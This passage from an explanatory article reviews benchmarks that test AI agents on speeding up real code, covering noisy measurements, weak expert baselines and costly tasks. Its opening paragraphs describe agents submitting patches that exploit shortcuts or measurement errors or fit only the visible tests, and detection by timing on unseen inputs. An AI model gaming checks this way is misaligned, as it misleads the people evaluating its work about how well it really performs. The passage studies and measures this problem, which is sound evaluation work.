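*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also warns that a large raw speed-up may come from a shortcut, a measurement error or a patch that fits only the visible tests. It covers twelve tasks with one run each, and a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

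Secret inputs make tailoring harder. HPCAgent-Bench times each submission on new inputs that the agent has not seen and returns only the speed-up. It flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions (0.5%) as suspicious. This rate can't be compared directly with GSO's 30% because the benchmarks use different agents, tasks and detection methods. New inputs offer less protection if they all share a property that a patch can exploit. For example, if no generated column had missing values, a patch that handled only complete columns would still look excellent.

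As with PerfArena's tree formula, it isn't always clear what should count as cheating. Experienced developers also cache results and add faster routes for particular cases, which is good engineering if those cases are common in real use. A repository's maintainers can judge whether a special case is worth the extra code because they know roughly how people use their library, which a single timing script doesn't show.

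### Unstable yardsticks and expensive tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the experts' patches are reliably faster than the original code. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and applied the benchmark's own rule for including a task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's patch faster in all 12 runs | Inclusion rule met in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
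|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

The GSO result looks worse than it is, because in most of the tasks that failed, the expert's patch still sped up the code in every run. The benchmark generally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 on every selected test, so a patch that usually reaches 1.25 on one of them can easily fall below 1.2 once in twelve runs.

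SWE-Perf's measurements were less noisy than those of the other two benchmarks, but it has a more serious problem. Half of its expert patches barely changed the running time, so agents have almost no improvement to match on those tasks.

The way He and colleagues selected the tasks may explain this. They searched thousands of code changes for unit tests that ran faster afterwards, which also picks up tests that were faster by luck. Repeating each measurement 20 times removes brief disturbances, but it doesn't help if the machine was slower throughout the runs of the original code, because the statistical test would then find a consistent difference. The experts' average gain of 10.85% is therefore doubtful as a human baseline, and so is the gap between it and the agents' scores.

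Reliable tasks take a lot of work to build. One of SWE-Perf's projects averages more than 220,000 unit tests per version, and running them can take over an hour. Testing agents is also slow. GSO and SWE-fficiency allow an agent three hours per task, and Ma and colleagues ran each agent only once per task. By contrast, a function-level benchmark can use hundreds of samples per problem to estimate eff@k.

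These benchmarks test skills that a function-level benchmark can't. A model can write an efficient sorting function if it knows a good algorithm, but to speed up a large library, it may have to work out why the library is slow and change a shared function without breaking the code that depends on it. GPT-5 mini solved 62.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for bug fixing in real repositories. But on SWE-fficiency, only 13% of its patches were correct and faster than the expert's, and 45% failed the tests.

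Even so, the benchmarks make the task easier by giving the agent a workload that is known to be slow. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers often start with a vaguer symptom, such as a rising response time on a dashboard, and have to find the operation that causes it. They suggest that future benchmarks should start with such symptoms, check memory use, and test the patch on workloads the agent has not fully seen.
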